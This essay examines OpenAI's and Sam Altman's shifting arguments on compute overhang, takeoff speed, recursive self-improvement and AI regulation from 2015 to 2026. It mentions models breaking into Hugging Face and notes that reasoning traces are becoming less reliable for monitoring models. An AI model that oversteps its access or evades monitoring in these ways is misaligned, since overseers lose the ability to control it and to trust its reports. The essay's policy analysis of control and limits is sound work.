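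A pause also doesn't have to end all at once. In the same 2023 post, OpenAI suggested that leading labs might someday agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. After the pause in the example, such a limit could allow compute of 3 in the first year and 9 in the second. But unused chips would keep accumulating, so any lab that broke the agreement could jump further ahead. A gradual restart works only if somebody can enforce the limit, or if it also covers the supply of chips.

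### Would an early AGI leave less compute unused?

There could also be plenty of spare compute even if AGI arrives early. If a lab had worked out how to build it in 2023, the largest training runs would have cost far less than the world could afford. Investors would have had an enormous incentive to pay for bigger ones, and companies could have taken chips from other work. Short timelines reduce the overhang only if labs are already buying nearly as much compute as they can.

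Altman has also tried to raise those limits. In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Lovely (2024), in *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, doubted that he would get it but noted that even 1% of that sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. If a shortage of compute keeps takeoff slow, Altman was trying to remove the constraint his argument relied on. Cheaper compute would also bring AGI closer without improving anyone's understanding of how to control it.

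The $7 trillion was only a reported figure for talks, but OpenAI did go on to expand greatly. Lovely later put its 2025 compute deals at up to $1.5 trillion. Spending on that scale also suggests that the labs of 2023 were far from the limit.

The most persuasive reply to Lovely is that new chips don't create an overhang if developers use them as soon as factories make them. One commenter on his post compared this to launching a rocket instead of blowing it up, since a launch releases the energy steadily. If every new chip goes straight into AI work, models improve gradually and developers can find problems along the way. On this view, it would be dangerous to neglect AI for twenty years while chips became cheap and plentiful, and then discover how to build AGI.

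This is a good answer to the charge that more chips always mean a faster takeoff. But a lab that built AGI could move chips from its chatbots to the new system, so chips already in use would still allow a sudden jump.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a small example of how quickly a lab can reallocate computing power. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work it analysed. Researchers assigned 17.2% more processors to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that compute under new restrictions "remains valuable and flexible". If researchers can move that much computing power in a week because of a security rule, they could presumably move it at least as fast for AGI.

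### Would the extra time do any good?

Alexander described hurrying as "burning timeline", meaning that it used up time to prepare, and he doubted that it would gain much time later. As he saw it, labs that rushed ahead hadn't kept their leads, and alignment researchers already had enough to study. He also worried that hurrying would help only if AI companies became "model citizens" just when their products were most lucrative, and if governments responded sensibly to the first crisis. If either failed, everyone would have given up years of preparation for nothing.

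OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 suggest that a lab can behave better than he feared, but the overhang argument depends on most of the leading labs slowing down at roughly the same time.

Nate Soares, who had commented on Altman's draft, disagreed about what causes a fast takeoff. He expected sharp changes that would have little to do with whether labs released their models gradually. For example, a system that learned to improve its own algorithms might become much stronger on the chips it already had, in which case using up the spare compute beforehand wouldn't slow it down much.

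OpenAI partly agreed, writing in the 2023 post that even if the transition started slowly, "we expect it to happen pretty quickly in the final stages". This is a large concession, because systems would be most dangerous and extra time would matter most in those stages. The case for hurrying then depends on gaining time somewhat earlier in takeoff, when systems are already capable enough to learn from but people can still correct mistakes.

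### What 2026 has shown about takeoff

Altman said in 2023 that he expected a "very slow takeoff", but by June 2025 he was calling AI's help with AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" (Fortune, 2025). Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop he had warned about in 2015, in which AI does the research that produces stronger AI. Altman wrote that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive. He also raised the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or even a month, and doing that much AI research in a month would be a fast takeoff by almost any definition.

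In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported that its AI agents had worked fewer total hours than its human researchers until June, but more than three times as many by mid-August. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as research output, but OpenAI was measuring how long the agents ran, which is a much weaker sign of progress.

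The agents' abilities are better evidence. OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though they also had much more compute.

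OpenAI expects progress to depend increasingly on the tasks AI can't yet do, and perhaps on compute. If compute does limit progress, a chip shortage could slow a takeoff, as OpenAI argued in 2023. But it would also strengthen Lovely's objection, because every large new supply of chips would shorten the delay.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, the company originally planned a fully autonomous system, but in 2026 began describing a "tandem" of people and machines. In September it said the system would work under human supervision, and admitted it didn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

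Pachocki, writing the same day, had a "strong expectation" that the recent speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He expected the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those of the previous three. He also reported that models' written reasoning was becoming a less reliable way to monitor them, partly because they could now do more without it. This is a problem for the claim that time during takeoff is especially valuable, because researchers can learn more from stronger models only if they can tell what those models are doing.

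Unlike the 2023 footnote, Pachocki's case for speed didn't mention compute overhang. His strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was that people would need them for defence against other AI systems. He also said OpenAI was concentrating on recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Kahn called the defence argument circular, since the proposed answer to the danger of powerful AI is more powerful AI. It isn't entirely circular, because a defender may need a model as strong as the attacker's. But the argument gives every lab a reason to hurry as long as any other lab is hurrying.

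Pachocki denied that greatly accelerating AI research was the right choice for the field as a whole, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Altman went further. On 30 November, he called for limits on how smart superintelligence could become relative to people, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. These limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases". A week later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reported that Altman wanted labs to agree on common limits to how fast AI can improve itself.

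Altman can say that the plan was always to move quickly while AI was weak and slow down as it became dangerous. But in 2023, OpenAI expected a shortage of spare compute to help slow AI development. Altman has since worked to make compute more plentiful, and he now needs an agreement among competitors to slow development instead.

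## What has Altman asked governments and rival labs to do, and how do critics read it?

Altman's call for a common speed limit is the latest in a series of requests that began before OpenAI existed. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, from early 2015, he wrote that every government should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence, and that the US would need a new agency to do it. He thought regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys".

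Under his proposal, companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without revealing how they built them. Beyond some checkpoint, governments could require developers to work only on computers with no network connection, let outsiders review parts of the code, and have a person approve each round of a program's self-improvement. The first SMI would have to be unable to harm humanity and have no effect on the world beyond watching for rival SMIs. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build such a thing, and he doubted the other safeguards would prevent anything except accidents.

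These rules would severely constrain OpenAI today. They would have kept its models on computers with no network connection, so the models couldn't have broken into Hugging Face. The rules would also require a person to approve each step of the research OpenAI hopes to automate. Altman dismissed the worry that regulation would let another country build AGI first, because he thought US companies were too far ahead for "a little bit of regulation" to matter.

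Altman's June 2015 email to Musk, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, ends with a plan for a "regulation letter". Altman wanted to release the letter once the lab was under way, with a message saying roughly that, "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

An innocent explanation is that people would listen more to someone running an AI lab. Altman had already published his essay, and no government was close to regulating AGI, so the delay probably did little harm. Still, he was willing to time a public appeal about safety to suit the lab.

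### A licence for future models

Altman made his best-known request on 16 May 2023, at a Senate subcommittee hearing. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he told Senator John Kennedy that he would create an agency to license any AI project above a certain level of capability, with the power to take the licence away. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping, and independent experts would check the results. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

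How much licensing would have constrained OpenAI depends on the threshold. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was for systems approaching AGI and that the models of the time didn't need one. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him for specifics, he said a threshold based on compute would be easiest, but he preferred one based on capabilities. He suggested licensing models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Earlier in the hearing he had called models' growing ability to manipulate and persuade one of his greatest concerns, so the manipulation criterion might have covered a model not much stronger than GPT-4.

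Altman rejected a six-month pause on training systems beyond GPT-4, which thousands of people had called for that spring. He asked what labs would do when the six months ended, and argued that audits and safety standards mattered more than a "calendar clock pause". He also said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so for six months, so the pause would have affected his company very little.

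Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a line from Altman's 2015 essay calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and added, "You may have had in mind the effect on, on jobs". He then asked Altman for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs and didn't mention that the essay was about human extinction. He said he expected future jobs to be better, and that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature".

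Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside Altman, pointed out that Altman's worst fear wasn't unemployment and that he hadn't told the senators what it was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". The same warning would apply to many technologies, and a senator who hadn't read the essay could have left the hearing without knowing that Altman had ever worried about extinction.

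Two weeks later, Altman was much more direct. He and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy and did not commit OpenAI to any action.

### The most demanding proposal

In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They suggested that governments might combine the leading AI projects into one, or that labs might agree to limit yearly growth in AI capabilities. They also expected the world to need an agency for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The AI agency could inspect any project above a certain threshold, demand audits, and restrict how developers deployed their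 systems.

This proposal would have constrained OpenAI more than anything else Altman has asked for since he started running the company, because outsiders could have told it to slow down. But it applied only to future systems. The founders thought the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies, and that companies should be free to build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits.

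They also wrote that they were building superintelligence because it would lead to a much better world, and because stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", since even a global surveillance regime might not work. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the post's claim that tracking compute and energy use might make an international inspectorate practical, because an agency that can find every large training run to inspect it can also find it to stop it. OpenAI could reply that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year, so a permanent ban would eventually have to cover small groups that inspectors couldn't find. This is a good argument against a permanent ban, but it doesn't rule out a long delay while training still requires runs large enough to detect.

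### From licences to a light touch

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have set binding rules for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and eventually pay for outside audits. They would not have needed a licence, so the bill was less strict than the rules Altman had asked for. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive talent out of California. The governor vetoed it.

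When Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about requiring companies to get government approval in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted a single, light federal framework that would "not slow us down". A licence is a form of approval in advance, so he was now warning against roughly what he had proposed two years earlier.

He cited competition with China as the reason. He had also raised it in 2023, when he warned Senator Peter Welch that a new agency might slow American industry and let China or someone else move faster. But at that time he treated this as a risk to manage while creating the agency, and in 2015 he had hardly treated it as a risk at all.

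By autumn 2026 Altman was asking for more again. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for compatible national and international standards, with common measurements and a shared way of reporting incidents. Constantin reports that Altman also asked the UN Security Council that month to back shared standards.

### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence that could rise as human abilities grow or as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

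Altman and Brockman's main reason for seeking shared limits is that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This goes further than Altman's earlier warnings, because it implies that solving alignment wouldn't be enough to justify building the strongest possible system. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

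But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Faisal adds that they set no timetable and gave governments no role, whereas Amodei had published detailed proposals for legislation hours earlier. According to Landymore, Amodei also announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Stephen Downes, who writes a newsletter about online learning, thought OpenAI's proposal was a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

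Downes is right about the text as written, because a limit without a number can't constrain anyone. But a first proposal to competitors may have to be vague, and OpenAI had at least suggested a measure.

That yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and lower is better for both. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's scores, measured before reinforcement learning, and argued that labs should use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its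 models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a basis for limits because labs keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips, and a compute limit wouldn't account for that progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, called perplexity a natural metric for limits in a comment included in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

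Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was less convinced. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised Pachocki for sharing the data and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but objected to using loss as a limit:

- It leaves out much of what makes a model capable. The Rupture Brief reports his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, about 0.904. Anthropic's index of capabilities gives them 127 and 142.5, because o1 gained so much from later training.
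- Each lab tests on its own private code, so one lab's 0.8 doesn't mean the same as another's.
- If labs can't improve the first stage of training, they will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made up to late 2025. It would have started to matter only with later models, whose scores have improved quickly.

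In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among models anyone can download, capabilities at a fixed perplexity still improved 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of the leading labs, but if it holds there, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of AI progress. Halving it would still be a large achievement, but labs would also need other limits, and Pachocki did propose using perplexity alongside other measurements.

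### Does Altman mean it?

Marcus vouched for Altman at the 2023 hearing, telling the senators that sitting next to him made his sincerity about these fears "very apparent physically". Altman had told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and was "doing this cuz I love it". But in a *Guardian* essay in August 2024, Marcus wrote that he and the Senate had probably been played, and complained that Altman hadn't mentioned an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator.

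Altman probably does believe that AI could be catastrophic. He could fail to mention a small stake and still be afraid of AI, and his manner in a hearing room was not strong evidence either way. Better evidence comes from his 2015 essays, which he wrote before he had an AI lab to promote or defend, and from the training pauses and the cancelled model in 2026, which required OpenAI to give something up.

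Nate Soares's suspicion that OpenAI was rationalising is compatible with that. Someone who loves building AI, and becomes famous for it, may find the arguments for building it more convincing than they should. Altman's requests give this some support. He asked for the strictest controls on development when he had no lab, asked for licences when they wouldn't yet apply to his products, and opposed advance approval once it might have delayed those products.

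But circumstances had also changed, as Chinese labs were much closer to American ones by 2025. In 2026, Altman moved back towards restraint when OpenAI had a great deal to lose from it. Soares's charge is also hard to test, since almost any convenient belief could be a rationalisation and some are true.

Scott Alexander was more worried about OpenAI's promises than its beliefs. On Astral Codex Ten, he compared the company's 2023 post to an imaginary ExxonMobil statement, excellent in itself, promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Environmentalists might be pleased, but they would notice that the company was still producing oil. The comparison fits the licensing proposal well, since Altman wanted licensing to apply later, and OpenAI then opposed a weaker bill that would have applied sooner. It fits 2026 less well, because an oil company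 that had twice stopped drilling for safety reasons would deserve more trust than the one Alexander imagined, even if it started again each time.

### Who gains from the warnings?

Other critics think the warnings themselves serve OpenAI. Brian Chau, a writer who later ran a group opposing AI regulation, treated them as advertising, on the theory that a product powerful enough to end the world must be worth buying. OpenAI did get a lot of attention in 2019 by declining to release GPT-2 in full. But Altman's 2015 essays predate OpenAI and its products, so he can't have invented the danger to sell them. He also passed up a chance to advertise it when Blumenthal read Altman's warning aloud on television. At most, Chau's theory explains why a company might find it useful to repeat a fear its chief executive already had.

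Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic in October 2023 of trying to capture regulation of the industry. Strict rules may hurt smaller companies more, because large ones can easily afford lawyers and auditors. At the Senate hearing, Marcus had warned of rules that "keep out the little players", and Hawley had said that agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they regulate. Neither accused Altman of wanting this.

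Altman said at the same hearing that the pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google", and that regulators should spare startups and open-source projects. But a startup that caught up with OpenAI would have lost this exemption and needed a licence from an agency that OpenAI had helped to design.

LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta was giving away models that a licensing system might have restricted. OpenAI's later conduct is also some evidence against his theory. A company that wanted licences to keep out competitors should have kept asking for them, especially as competition grew, but by 2025 Altman had turned against approval in advance.

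In *Scientific American* in August 2023, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued that talk of extinction, including the statement Altman had signed, draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and fake pornography. *Governance of superintelligence* gives them some support, because it uses the danger of future systems to argue for lighter regulation of current ones.

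The Senate hearing doesn't support these critics. The senators asked mostly about elections, copyright, privacy, jobs and children, and Altman said near the end that it was "appropriate" to have spent most of the time on current risks. It was Marcus, who was far more critical of OpenAI, who observed that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks". Paying attention to one kind of risk also doesn't have to mean neglecting the other. Independent audits, which Altman asked for in 2023, could test a model for both.

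None of these motives would make Altman's arguments wrong. His warning that AI might escape human control could be true whether he gives it out of fear or to impress investors, and a licensing system could be a good idea even if OpenAI would profit from it. His motives matter more where outsiders have to take his company's word. Pachocki proposed limits that labs would cross only after reaching a milestone in monitoring their models, but OpenAI measures its perplexity on code that nobody else can see, and its proposal doesn't say who would check whether it has reached the milestone. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of putting outside evaluators inside the labs. With such evaluators, other labs could rely on the limits without deciding whether Altman is sincere.
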